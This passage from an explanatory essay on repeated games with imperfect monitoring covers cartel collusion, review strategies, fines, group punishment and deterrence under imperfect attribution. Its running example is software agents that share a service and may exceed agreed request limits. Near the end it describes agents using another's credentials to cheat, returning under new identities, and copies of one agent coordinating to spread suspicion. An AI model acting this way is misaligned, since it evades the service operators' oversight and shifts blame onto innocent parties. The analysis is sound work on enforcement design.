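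The number of firms works in the same direction. Porter found that the best total output never falls as firms join and reaches the total Cournot output in the limit, which makes precise Stigler's observation that collusion is impossible for many firms. Suppose ten firms instead of two share the monopoly output of 150. Each now produces 15, and an extra unit adds profit at a rate of 135 instead of 75, since a smaller firm loses less when the price falls on the units it already sells. Each of the ten firms earns about 1,506 more per period from collusion than from Cournot output, compared with 1,250 for each of the two. The gain from an extra unit has therefore grown by 80 per cent and the gain from collusion by only 20 per cent, while an extra unit has the same effect on the market price whoever produces it.

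### Why the best scheme uses only two futures

Porter compared only trigger rules that punish by returning to Cournot output. A cartel could punish in many other ways. Green and Porter noted that firms might make the price war longer the further the price fell below the trigger. Firms could also produce something between the collusive and Cournot outputs after a slightly low price, or more than the Cournot output after a very low one.

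Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, removed the restriction to trigger rules and looked for the best equilibrium of the Green–Porter model among the symmetric ones, where the firms always act alike. Two output levels and two sets of prices completely describe an optimal equilibrium. The firms produce the first output as long as the price stays in the first set. When it leaves that set, they switch to the second output and keep producing it as long as the price stays in the second set.

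The first part of the argument concerns which prices to punish. In the duopoly with 90 units each, a price near 100 is about 5 per cent more likely if one firm produces an extra unit than if both comply, and a price near 80 is about 10 per cent more likely. Suppose the cartel punishes both kinds of price mildly. It could punish prices near 100 a little less and prices near 80 a little more, so that compliant firms face the same expected punishment as before. A firm that overproduced would then expect more punishment than before, because overproduction raises the likelihood of prices near 80 by a larger proportion. The cartel could therefore reduce punishment overall and still deter overproduction.

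The cartel can keep shifting punishment from prices with lower likelihood ratios to prices with higher ones until a single cutoff separates them. Above the cutoff, firms face the worst future that any symmetric equilibrium can deliver, and below it they face the best. Economists call this a bang-bang property. Pearce's survey explains it the same way, noting that a cartel generally loses efficiency if it punishes a wider range of prices less severely, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well.

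With a normally distributed shock, lower prices are always stronger evidence of overproduction, so the cartel punishes all prices below some level. Wolitzky calls this a tail test. The general principle is to punish the prices with the highest likelihood ratios, which are not always the lowest prices. If demand occasionally collapses for reasons unrelated to the firms, one extra unit of output may barely raise the probability of a price of 20. A cartel in such a market would do better to punish moderately low prices but not extremely low ones.

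Greater patience raises the average payoff in the duopoly, though it did not with the overload alarm. More patient firms face a larger threat of punishment, so they can set a lower trigger relative to the expected price and punish only after prices that are rarer and stronger evidence of cheating. If δ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, each firm produces about 81 under the best trigger agreement, and average profit rises from about 10,650 to about 10,780.

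A punishment can be harsher than a return to Cournot output. If both firms produced more than that for a while, they would earn less than 10,000 each. But each would then gain by cutting its output, which raises the price. To hold the firms to such a punishment, the cartel must make a return to collusion more likely after a low price than after a high one. This reverses the test used in the normal phase, so a scheme with two outputs may need two different sets of prices.

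### Promises backed by promises

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) sets out the general version of a method for comparing all possible rules without listing them. The method studies payoffs instead of strategies, and its central idea is self-generation.

An agreement can be thought of as a promise of a certain average payoff. The parties receive part of that payoff from what they earn today and the rest through a new promise about the future, which may depend on the signal they see. The new promises must make it worthwhile for everyone to do their part today, and the parties must be able to keep them in the same way tomorrow. A set of payoffs is self-generating if the parties can deliver each payoff in it using today's earnings and promises of future payoffs drawn only from the same set. If a self-generating set is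 bounded, each payoff in it can be achieved in some equilibrium.

The throttling agents can sustain a set containing only the payoffs 1.875 and 0. To deliver 1.875, both throttle today, which contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. They then promise 1.875 again, except that after an alarm the public draw replaces it with 0 about 7 per cent of the time. This promise contributes the other 1.775. The threat of 0 is just enough to keep both agents throttling. To deliver 0, both cheat today and promise 0 again. Neither promise relies on a payoff outside the set, so the agents can go on like this for ever.

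Now suppose the agents hoped for 1.95. Throttling today again contributes 0.1. The promised future value can be at most 1.95, and after an alarm it must fall by about 0.13 on average to deter cheating. Alarms sound in 5 per cent of compliant periods, so the promised value averages at most 1.943. The total is 0.1 + 0.95 × 1.943, or about 1.946, so the agents cannot quite achieve 1.95.

Promises must stay in a bounded set because otherwise the agents could make up the shortfall by promising more than 1.95 tomorrow, still more the day after, and so on without limit. Each day's promise would look consistent with the next, but nobody would ever receive the payoff.

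The same reasoning can be used to calculate the best equilibrium. One starts with a set of payoffs that is certainly too large, such as everything from 0 to 2, and discards any payoff the agents cannot deliver using promises from that set. The highest payoff left is about 1.994. Repeating the step with the smaller set lowers it to about 1.988, and each further round removes 5 per cent of the remaining distance to 1.875. The payoffs that survive every round are exactly the equilibrium payoffs. In general, each payoff is a list with one number for each party, and researchers usually have to carry out the rounds by computer.

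In the same work, Pearce and colleagues strengthened the bang-bang result by showing that, under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must use extreme promises after every history. They also proved that greater patience never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs. Wolitzky explains that the bang-bang result needs either a signal that varies continuously, like a price, or a public draw. If the signal takes only a few values and there is no public draw, the parties may have to use intermediate punishments, as the throttling agents did when they settled for two periods without cooperation after every alarm.

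If the parties can treat one another differently, the set of payoffs has extreme points besides the best and the worst, and an efficient scheme may move among all these points in complicated ways.

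## Waiting for more evidence before punishing

Every rule so far responds to an alarm or a price as soon as it arrives. The throttling agents could instead let several periods pass and judge them together. Several periods provide more evidence than one, but waiting gives a cheat more time before anyone responds. Agents that can see the evidence as it builds up will also adjust their behaviour to it.

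### Holding back the alarms

The 1991 article by Pearce and colleagues treats the delay in reporting as a variable. Suppose the service records overload alarms but reports them to the agents only at the end of each block of m periods. If the alarm sounded in all m periods, the agents use a public random draw to decide whether to stop throttling for good. After any other report, they start a new block with a clean record.

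When m = 2, compliant agents fail a report with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If one agent cheats in one of the two periods, the probability rises to 0.45 × 0.05, or 2.25 per cent. Cheating gains the agent 1 and raises the chance of failure by 2 percentage points, so a failed report must reduce each agent's total payoff, the discounted sum of its later earnings, by 1 / 0.02 = 50. The required reduction was 2.5 when the agents reacted to each alarm.

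Compliant agents lose 0.0025 × 50 = 0.125 per report on average, which is what they used to lose in every period. Reports now come every two periods, so the loss per period halves. The saving comes from using a single punishment to deter cheating in both periods. The alarm from the other period multiplies the probability of failure by 0.05 whether or not the agent cheats, so the likelihood ratio of a failed report remains 9.

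For a block of m periods, the punishment must cost

g / ((b − a)aᵐ⁻¹) = 2.5 × 20ᵐ⁻¹,

and the agents' average payoff is

V = R − (g / (ℓ − 1)) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δᵐ).

The last fraction is slightly more than 1/m, so the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the block. Deterring one cheat per block is enough to deter more. An agent that cheats in both periods of a two-period block gains about 2 but raises the chance of failure by 20 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 10.

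| Periods per report | Chance that compliant agents fail | Punishment needed | Average payoff V | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 | 1.875 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 50 | 1.94 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1,000 | 1.96 | 0.998 |

The agents' harshest threat is to end all cooperation, a loss of at most R / (1 − δ). That is 40 at δ = 0.95 and 200 at δ = 0.99, so agents with δ = 0.99 can use two-period reports but not three-period ones. Each extra period requires a punishment 20 times as large. Sufficiently patient agents can make the block as long as they like and bring V as close to 2 as they like, whereas patience did not reduce the loss when they saw every alarm immediately.

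At δ = 0.95 even the two-period rule cannot be sustained, but the agents can still use a two-period report. They always stop cooperating for good after two alarms, and do so with a probability of about 2.5 per cent after one. This deters cheating and gives them a payoff of about 1.91, compared with 1.875.

### What goes wrong when the agents see the early alarms

Besides withholding the alarm, the service would have to wait until the end of the block to settle accounts, because each agent could otherwise tell from its own earnings whether the alarm had sounded.

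Suppose that, before the second period begins, agents with δ = 0.99 learn whether the first period had an alarm. In 95 per cent of blocks it had none. The agents then cannot fail the report whatever they do, so both cheat in the second period and earn 0. If the first period had an alarm, a second would reduce their payoff by about 50, so both comply.

Both agents now cheat in the first period too. After an alarm, each agent earns 2 in the second period but faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, so it expects about −0.5. Without an alarm, it expects 0. An alarm therefore lowers an agent's expected payoff by only about 0.5. Cheating in the first period makes an alarm 40 percentage points more likely, which lowers the agent's expected payoff by about 0.2, less than the 1 it gains from cheating.

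A cartel that judged two periods' prices together would run into the same trouble. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes three reactions. First, a firm overproduces after seeing a high first price, because a price war has become unlikely, and cuts back after seeing a low one. Second, each firm overproduces in the first period because it can correct its output later. Third, each firm overproduces further because it expects its rival to share the cost of cutting back if the first price is low. Sannikov and Skrzypacz attribute the agreement's collapse to the third reaction, because a single decision-maker would only benefit from being able to adjust.

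### Reviewing one party's record

That distinction suggests that reviews should do better when only one party's conduct is hidden. Roy Radner studied this case with a principal, such as an owner, and an agent, such as a manager whose effort the owner cannot see. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner 1981) considers a relationship with a known number of periods. If there are enough periods, the two sides can approximately sustain an arrangement that both prefer to the one-period equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain more than a small amount by departing from it. Cooperation survives the known end because the approximation allows for the small gain from cheating near the end. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner 1985) shows that fully efficient behaviour is possible when both sides care only about their long-run averages,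 and extends the analysis to parties who discount the future.

In Radner's review strategy, the principal adds up the agent's results over a long block of periods and compares the total with a standard set slightly below what an honest agent would normally achieve. An agent that passes starts a new review, while one that fails goes through a penalty phase first.

Suppose the operator of the online service reviews a customer once every 100 periods and suspends it if the alarm has sounded more than 12 times in that time. A compliant customer sets off five alarms on average and fails about 0.15 per cent of reviews. One that cheats throughout sets off 45 on average and is almost certain to fail.

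In about half of all reviews, a customer that has complied so far enters the last eight periods with four alarms or fewer. It can then cheat in all eight without any risk, because eight more alarms would bring its total to at most 12. Over the whole review, the margin of seven alarms above the expected number leaves room for cheating in about 17 periods.

Longer reviews leave room for cheating in a smaller share of periods. Over 10,000 periods, the random variation in the number of alarms is ten times as large as over 100, so a margin of 70 alarms gives a compliant customer about the same protection. That margin leaves room for about 175 cheats, or less than 2 per cent of periods. The customer must be patient enough to fear a penalty that may be thousands of periods away.

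*Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) studies how much can be gained in this way. It lets a principal or mediator who can commit to a plan keep the performance signals private, which allows review strategies and more elaborate schemes. The gains are small. As δ approaches 1, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate, as a power of 1 − δ, as when everyone sees the signals. The result assumes pairwise identification, which roughly means that one party's deviation can be distinguished from another's using the signals. The shared overload alarm fails that condition, which is why withholding it can help so much.

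### Testing the whole record

Capitaine and colleagues replace the count of alarms with a statistical test of whether players are mixing their actions in the agreed proportions. They compare the problem to anti-doping control under the Athlete Biological Passport, in which officials test whether an athlete's readings over time are consistent with natural variation.

Their first test uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and whose expected value never exceeds 1 while the player complies. It works like the wealth of a gambler who bets each round on the player's next action, at odds that would be fair if the player kept to the agreement. Against a compliant player, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the chance that the gambler's wealth reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the betting goes on.

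Suppose two players have each agreed to choose action X half the time and action Y the other half. The test estimates how often a player chooses each action from the earlier rounds, after adding one imaginary observation of each. Each round, it multiplies the running total by the estimated frequency of the action just taken, divided by the agreed frequency. If a player chooses X every time, the total is 1 after one round, 1.33 after two and 2 after three. To keep the chance of ever punishing two innocent players below 5 per cent, the test sets the limit at 2 / 0.05 = 40. The total is 28 after eight rounds of X and 51 after nine, so punishment begins after the ninth.

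A player that chose X 70 per cent of the time would typically go undetected for about 70 rounds. Smaller deviations take longer to detect, and the players must be patient enough to care about a punishment that far away. Capitaine and colleagues also settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may still gain slightly by deviating.

The test is not guaranteed to detect a player that builds up a good record before deviating. After 1,000 rounds split evenly between X and Y, the running total has fallen to about 0.04. If the player then chooses X every time, the total takes about 125 rounds to reach 40, compared with nine if the player had chosen X from the start.

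The second test removes this advantage by judging each batch of rounds separately. It triggers permanent punishment if the frequencies within any one batch differ too much from the agreed ones, so a good record in one batch doesn't protect a player in the next. Within a batch, a player can gain only by drifting from the agreed frequencies by less than the tolerance or by taking its most profitable actions early, and both gains are bounded. Longer batches make false punishments rarer but give a player more time to cheat.

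For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an approximation error of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds. At ten rounds a second, one batch would last about 31 hours. The players must also be so patient that delaying a payoff by a whole batch reduces its weight by less than 1 per cent. These figures are sufficient for the proof, but shorter batches may work in practice.

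False punishment under the batch test is certain to happen eventually if the agreement involves any real mixing, but it comes late enough on average that the players lose little. Capitaine and colleagues recommend the first test where players are risk-averse or care about fairness to the innocent, and the batch test where a deviator might change its behaviour to evade detection.

### Good news and bad news

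The agents could also try to respond faster. Under perfect monitoring, this always helps because a cheater has less time to profit. With noisy signals, the effect depends on the kind of signal.

Suppose overloads occur at random moments, at a constant rate that makes the chance of an alarm in an hour 5 per cent when all the agents cooperate and 45 per cent when one cheats. If the agents reset their request limits every half hour, cheating makes an alarm in any one period about ten times as likely. This ratio approaches 11.7 as the period gets shorter, so an alarm remains strong evidence of cheating however short the period.

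Now suppose the service has no alarm and instead sends confirmations at random moments when it has spare capacity. They arrive three times an hour on average if both agents throttle and once an hour if one cheats. The agents therefore have to punish when no confirmation arrives, which is common in a short period even if both throttle. Receiving none for an hour is 7.4 times as likely if one agent cheats as if both throttle, but receiving none for 12 minutes is less than 1.5 times as likely.

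| Time between decisions | V when agents punish an alarm | V when agents punish silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| 30 minutes | 1.89 | 1.42 |
| 15 minutes | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 12 minutes | 1.90 | 0 |

Pearce and colleagues proved both patterns for a prisoner's dilemma with signals of this kind. Some cooperation can survive with bad news however often the players move, but with good news, frequent moves end cooperation however patient the players are.

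Delayed reports would help here as well. If the service released its confirmations once an hour, the agents could change their limits as often as they liked and still average about 1.5. An hour without any confirmation would have to trigger a punishment that lowers each agent's payoff by about 10, which agents with δ = 0.95 can threaten.

### When the noise never stops

A market price or a load reading is neither good news nor bad news. It moves all the time, and each moment adds a little information. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that for firms in this position, the ability to act very often makes collusion impossible. Their result needs three conditions:

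- Information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- Firms can respond to it quickly.
- The signal depends only on total output, so it cannot show who overproduced.

The duopoly from the previous section illustrates the effect when only the frequency of output decisions changes, while the firms' patience and the price noise over any given stretch of time stay the same. If the firms set output four times as often, each average price they see covers a quarter of the time, and its standard deviation doubles from 20 to 40. The table shows the most that each firm can earn above its Cournot profit of 10,000 if the firms punish by returning to Cournot output permanently.

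| Firms set output | Standard deviation of the price between decisions | Profit above Cournot |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 32 periods | 3.5 | 0 |
| Once every 8 periods | 7 | about 930 |
| Every period | 20 | about 650 |
| 4 times a period | 40 | about 300 |
| 8 times a period | 57 | about 80 |
| 16 times a period | 80 | 0 |

When decisions come four times as often, a cheat that lasts for one decision gains a quarter as much, so a quarter of the increase in the chance of a price war is enough to deter it. But noise now hides the extra output more, and the same trigger rule is only half as sensitive to it. The firms can therefore cut the chance of a false war at each decision only by about half. With four times as many decisions, false wars become about twice as frequent. As the interval between decisions shrinks further, false wars become so frequent that they wipe out the whole gain from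 collusion.

Harsher punishments would let the firms keep colluding at a slightly faster pace of play, but they would not change the limit. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that the best payoff falls to the Cournot level even if a price war could permanently reduce profits to zero and the cartel had to deter only one particular deviation. They extend the result to firms that treat each other differently and to firms that can pay each other.

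Patience still helps, as it did in the duopoly. If the interval between decisions is fixed, sufficiently patient firms come close to full collusion. More frequent decisions reduce discounting between decisions, which helps, but each decision is then based on less new information, and this loss outweighs the benefit.

In one version of their model, prices are correlated over time, and the price makes it easy to tell whether the firms have been sharing the monopoly output or competing. Collusion is still impossible because the price level reflects the firms' combined output over some time, while deterrence depends on how much a brief increase in one firm's output changes what its rival sees next.

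Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to the cartel of companies that produced lysine, an animal-feed additive. The cartel first tried to enforce a target price and failed. Its members then had their trade association collect output figures from each company every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The cartel now relied on monthly reports instead of a continuous flow of prices, and it could also identify the company at fault.

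Laboratory evidence for the effect is weak. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) had 96 subjects play a duopoly in which each saw only a noisy price. Depending on the group, subjects could change their output every period, every two periods or every three. The payoffs made collusion an equilibrium only with the two-period interval. Over the whole experiment the three groups cooperated at rates of 25, 25 and 21 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant.

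In the early games, subjects who could act every period cooperated most, as common sense would predict. Their cooperation then declined, while that of the two-period group did not. In the last two of seven games, the two-period group cooperated most, but its lead over the every-period group was not statistically significant. With only four independent groups of subjects per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It gives only tentative support to the idea that people learn from experience that reacting too fast is harmful.

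### Agents that act many times a second

Software agents can change their behaviour far more often than a cartel can. If the throttling agents set their limits ten times a second and value a payoff an hour away at 95 per cent of an immediate one, the future cooperation each could lose is worth about 700,000 times what it earns by complying for a tenth of a second. If each tenth of a second had its own alarm with the original error rates, the agents could use five-period reports and earn an average payoff of about 1.975.

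Making decisions every tenth of a second is enough to produce a threat of that size, about 1.4 million times the gain from one cheat, but it does not ensure that the evidence about each decision stays equally good. A load reading that fluctuates continuously provides less information about each decision as decisions become more frequent, and agents that respond to every reading then face the same problem as Sannikov and Skrzypacz's duopolists. Hard failures, such as a crash that cheating makes more likely, are discrete bad news and remain usable as evidence at any speed.

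The harm comes from how quickly the agents can respond to fresh evidence, not from the number of requests they send. An agent can send thousands of requests a second under a limit that it may change only once an hour. For the agents in the example, a fixed limit would also be easier to enforce than a delayed report, because they could not be trusted to ignore early readings and could infer an overload from their own response times. If the service accepts a new limit only on the hour, an agent that learns of an early overload cannot act on it until the hour ends.

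The interval should not be too long either. In the duopoly, firms that set their output once every 32 periods could not collude at all, because a firm that cheated profited for so long before its rival could respond.

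## Punishing the likely culprit instead of everyone

When the throttling agents punish an overload, both stop cooperating, each loses 2 per period, and nobody receives what they lose. They have no better option, because the shared alarm does not show which of them to punish. If the evidence pointed to one agent, that agent could compensate the other.

### A fine instead of a breakdown

Suppose the service gives each agent its own alarm, which both agents can see. Each alarm has the original error rates, 5 and 45 per cent, and responds only to its own agent's conduct. At the end of each period, an agent whose alarm sounded pays the other a fine.

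The fine must be at least 2.5, the same loss per alarm that deterred cheating under the joint punishment. A compliant agent therefore still loses an average of 0.125 per period to its own false alarms, but it also receives 0.125 from its partner's, so V rises from 1.875 to 2. The fines transfer value between the agents instead of destroying it. If 1 per cent of each payment were lost in transfer, V would be 1.999.

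No court enforces the payment, so an agent will pay only if it prefers paying to refusing. Unlike cheating, a refusal is visible, so the agents can respond by ending cooperation permanently without risking a false alarm. At δ = 0.95, refusing would forfeit future cooperation worth 38 in total, far more than the payment of 2.5. Paying is worthwhile for any δ above about 0.56, almost the same threshold as for the joint punishment.

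A fine is also easier to carry out than a breakdown, because B loses 2.5 if it forgives A. The lysine cartel had a similar rule for members that had oversold.

### Paying with future payoffs

Agents that cannot send money can compensate each other by throttling. After an alarm against A alone, A throttles for a period while B does not, which lowers A's payoff by 3 and raises B's by only 1. At δ = 0.95, the agents need to apply this penalty after about 89 per cent of such alarms, and to repeat it after about 86 per cent of any alarms against A during the penalty. If they ignore alarms against both of them at once, and alarms against B during A's penalty, their average payoff is about 1.92.

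This rule responds to each alarm separately, so greater patience hardly improves it. The agents could instead keep a running count of the alarms against each of them. Over 100 periods, each compliant agent sets off about five alarms, and the two counts typically differ by about three. Over 10,000 periods, each sets off about 500, and the counts typically differ by about 30. If alarms against A cancel alarms against B, only the difference requires wasteful punishment, and patient agents can wait longer before settling it.

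Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) generalized this result in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. If the parties are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each party more than it could secure on its own, including payoffs as close to full cooperation as they like. The central condition is that, in some patterns of play, no deviation by one party changes the probabilities of the public signals in the same way as a deviation by another. When both agents throttle, separate alarms meet this condition but the shared alarm does not. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a summary drawing on Pearce's survey, also requires that the signals distinguish between a single party's own possible actions. In an *Erratum*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin later replaced the faulty proof of one lemma, which still holds.

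The condition requires only that the evidence differ between culprits, even slightly. Suppose the service has one overload alarm with the original error rates, and each alarm names one agent. When an agent has cheated, the alarm names the right one 60 per cent of the time, and a false alarm is equally likely to name either. The named agent pays the other. Cheating raises an agent's chance of paying by 24.5 percentage points and its chance of being paid by 15.5, a net 9 points, so the fine must be about 11. Compliant agents still average 2 because the fines cancel out.

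The more patient the agents are, the weaker this evidence can be. No agent will pay a fine larger than the value of future cooperation, which is 38 at δ = 0.95, so the alarm must identify the right agent at least 53 per cent of the time. At δ = 0.99, 50.6 per cent is enough.

The general proof does not need money. A draft of *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) describes the standard method as transferring future payoffs among the players. After a signal that points to A, the parties move to a future that is slightly worse for A and slightly better for B, at a rate of exchange that keeps a weighted total constant. They choose these futures from a set of payoffs with a smooth edge, just inside the best payoffs available. Moving along a curved edge loses some payoff, but the loss shrinks with the square of the distance moved. An alarm must lower A's average future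 payoff by about 0.13 at δ = 0.95 but by only 0.0025 at δ = 0.999, a distance over which the edge is almost straight.

*Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) gives conditions of the same kind under which the result holds even when the parties do not know how the signals depend on their actions.

### Group punishment in larger groups

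Suppose 20 agents share the service, each with its own alarm. As before, each earns 2 when all throttle, gains 1 by cheating, and earns 0 once cooperation ends. If all 20 comply, at least one alarm sounds in 64 per cent of periods. If one cheats, this rises only to 79 per cent, so "some alarm sounded" has a likelihood ratio of 1.24. The agents cannot sustain cooperation by punishing everyone after any alarm, however patient they are.

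A rule could require several alarms before everyone is punished. The table compares these rules with fining each agent whose own alarm sounds and dividing the fine among the other 19.

| Response | Chance of a false punishment per period | Loss each punished agent must face | V | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish all after 1 alarm or more | 64% | – | none | – |
| Punish all after 2 or more | 26% | 6.6 | 0.25 | 0.964 |
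| Punish all after 3 or more | 7.5% | 14 | 0.94 | 0.937 |
| Punish all after 4 or more | 1.6% | 47 | 1.25 | 0.974 |
| Punish all after 5 or more | 0.26% | 223 | 1.43 | 0.994 |
| Punish all after 6 or more | 0.03% | 1,411 | 1.54 | 0.999 |
| Fine each agent after its own alarm | 5% per agent | 2.5 | 2 | 0.56 |

A higher threshold provides better evidence, but it also makes any one agent's conduct less likely to decide the outcome, so the threat must grow several-fold with each extra alarm, as it did when the two agents waited for longer reports. In the 2026 version of their paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this problem is general. If the parties can only prosper or suffer together, cooperation in a large group requires 1 / (1 − δ) to be exponentially large relative to the number of parties. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider this practically impossible.

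The model assumes some independent noise in each party's conduct or its result. Without noise, a signal that shows only whether anyone cheated could sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because it would always reveal a member's cheating. If every member occasionally errs by accident, the signal in a large group will indicate cheating almost all the time.

Economists had already studied what happens when a group grows while its patience stays fixed. Sugaya and Wolitzky trace this work to a 1980 article by Edward Green. That article and later ones gave conditions under which members of a very large group act almost as if each period were the last. Green required the signal to change smoothly with the distribution of actions, so that one member among thousands barely affects it. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion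 for signals that satisfy differential privacy, a computer science standard under which one person's data can change the probability of any result only slightly. Every signal then has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Sugaya and Wolitzky study how much information a group of N members needs to cooperate. They measure information by channel capacity, C, the most that the signal can reveal on average about what all the members did. If (1 − δ)N / C is large, cooperation is impossible with any strategy, including fines. A market price reveals a roughly fixed amount however many firms are selling, so a larger cartel relying on it needs proportionately more patience. Ratings on eBay avoid this problem because each seller has its own, so the information grows with the number of sellers.

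Random auditing comes close to the best that a group can do with limited information. Suppose the service can check only two randomly chosen agents out of 20 each period, with the original error rates. Each agent is then checked with probability 1/10, so the fine must be ten times larger, or 25. That is still less than 38, so agents with δ = 0.95 will pay it and V remains 2. If the service could check only one agent per period, the fine would have to be 50, and agents would refuse to pay it.

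Real groups often punish individual violators instead of everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It monitors each producer's sales, and it can search violators' sugar shacks, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms. Its members do not seem to fear a price war. The federation shows that targeted penalties work at this scale, but it has legal powers that the throttling agents lack, so its example does not show that such penalties would work without outside enforcement.

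### Many suspects and one victim

So far each agent has had its own alarm, or at least an alarm whose errors did not favour anyone. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies deterrence when the victim has to infer the culprit, with cyberattacks as the main case.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender sees a signal that either points to a suspect or suggests that nothing happened. Retaliating against the culprit raises her payoff by y, and retaliating against an innocent party lowers it by 1 − y, so she retaliates only when her confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. An attacker with an opportunity strikes if its gain, divided by the harm retaliation would do to it, exceeds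 the resulting increase in its probability of facing retaliation.

Some attacks occur here because some attackers have a lot to gain, so retaliation is based on real suspicion. The throttling agents, by contrast, know that everyone they punish is innocent.

The more a defender suspects one attacker, the less it suspects the others. Suppose either A or B has attacked, and a signal that is right three times out of four names B. If A and B are equally likely to attack, B is guilty with probability 75 per cent. If A attacks three times as often as B, the same signal leaves only an even chance that B is guilty. A defender who needs 70 per cent confidence would punish B in the first case but not in the second. Knowing this, B attacks more, which makes A look less guilty. An aggressive attacker therefore encourages all the others to attack, even though none of them gains directly from its attacks.

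Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender who concentrates on her most aggressive adversaries makes it easier for the others to avoid blame. They also prove that their model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others, so if all of them attacked twice as often, none would become less suspect.

### When better detection backfires

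The model distinguishes three errors: false alarms, missed attacks, and attacks blamed on the wrong party. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender attributes the newly detected ones correctly, or if her ability to identify culprits stays the same. But missing an attack is better than detecting it with evidence too weak to justify punishing the culprit, because such evidence makes signals that point to others less reliable.

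In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran must be more than 75 per cent confident that a state attacked before retaliating against it. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any signs it sees of a Saudi attack are conclusive. Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 per cent.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. If the attackers kept their old strategies, only 38 per cent of apparently Saudi attacks would be Saudi, so Iran would stop retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia would then attack at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli would fall from 76 to 62 per cent, and Iran would stop retaliating for those too. In the new equilibrium, both countries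 attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates.

Better evidence can do harm even when there is only one suspect. In another example, the defender needs 50 per cent confidence to retaliate, and her signal appears after 75 per cent of attacks and in 25 per cent of cases without one. The signal's likelihood ratio is 3, and the attacker strikes a quarter of the time, which is just often enough to make her willing to retaliate. She then gains the ability to find code that identifies the attacker beyond doubt, but only after a quarter of attacks. Signals without the code now follow 50 per cent of attacks and still appear in 25 per cent of cases without one, so their likelihood ratio is only 2. The attacker now strikes a third of the time, because she would not act on these weaker signals if attacks were rarer.

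Both failures arise because the defender decides after seeing the evidence. If she committed to a rule in advance, she could ignore any distinction in the evidence that weakened her threat. Baliga and colleagues show that commitment makes every attacker less likely to attack, though the best rule is not harsher after every signal. In their example, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after both a weak signal and a strong one, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. With commitment, she never retaliates after the weak signal and retaliates 75 per cent of the time after the strong one, and the attacker strikes at only a quarter of opportunities. As in the cartel's tail test, she saves punishment for the strongest evidence.

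Adding a milder penalty can also weaken deterrence. A defender who has only a severe penalty may use it on moderately good evidence, but if she also has a mild one, she may use that instead whenever she is unsure.

### Forged and shared identities

In a false-flag operation, an attacker makes its attack look like someone else's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics using North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues extend the model so that one attacker can imitate others, and find that the most attractive parties to imitate are more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or copy. When an attack seems to come from a party with a bad record and a recognizable style, other parties attract little suspicion.

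Fines create a further temptation. If B exceeds its limit while using A's credentials, B gains 1 from the extra capacity and its own alarm does not sound. A's alarm sounds 45 per cent of the time, and A then pays B the fine. B averages 4 per period and A averages −2, so the fine doubles B's gain from cheating. Paying the fine to a third party would remove B's extra reward, but B would still gain 1 at no risk to itself.

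The paper does not discuss AI agents, but parts of its model carry over to them. When many agents use a service, any of several could have caused an overload, and the logs may identify only an account or an access key. If agents from five firms share one key, an alarm on that key doesn't show which agent was at fault, so the firms face joint punishment again. The problem mostly disappears if one firm runs all the agents, because it can pay the fine whichever agent was at fault.

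Other assumptions fit less well. The model has a fixed list of attackers, each of which suffers when the defender retaliates, but an agent that can return under a new identity suffers little. The attackers also act one at a time and for their own gain, whereas copies of one agent could act together to spread suspicion across the group. These differences probably make deterrence harder than it is in the model, so reliable identification would have to come before any system of fines.

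### Parties that cannot or will not pay

Even a correctly identified agent may be unable to pay its fine. The throttling agents' fines cancel out in the long run, but over 100 periods one agent's net payments can easily reach 8, and the imbalance exceeds 15 about one time in 20. An agent without that much in reserve would have to pay in kind or borrow from its partner, and the fine would deter it less if it expected to run out.

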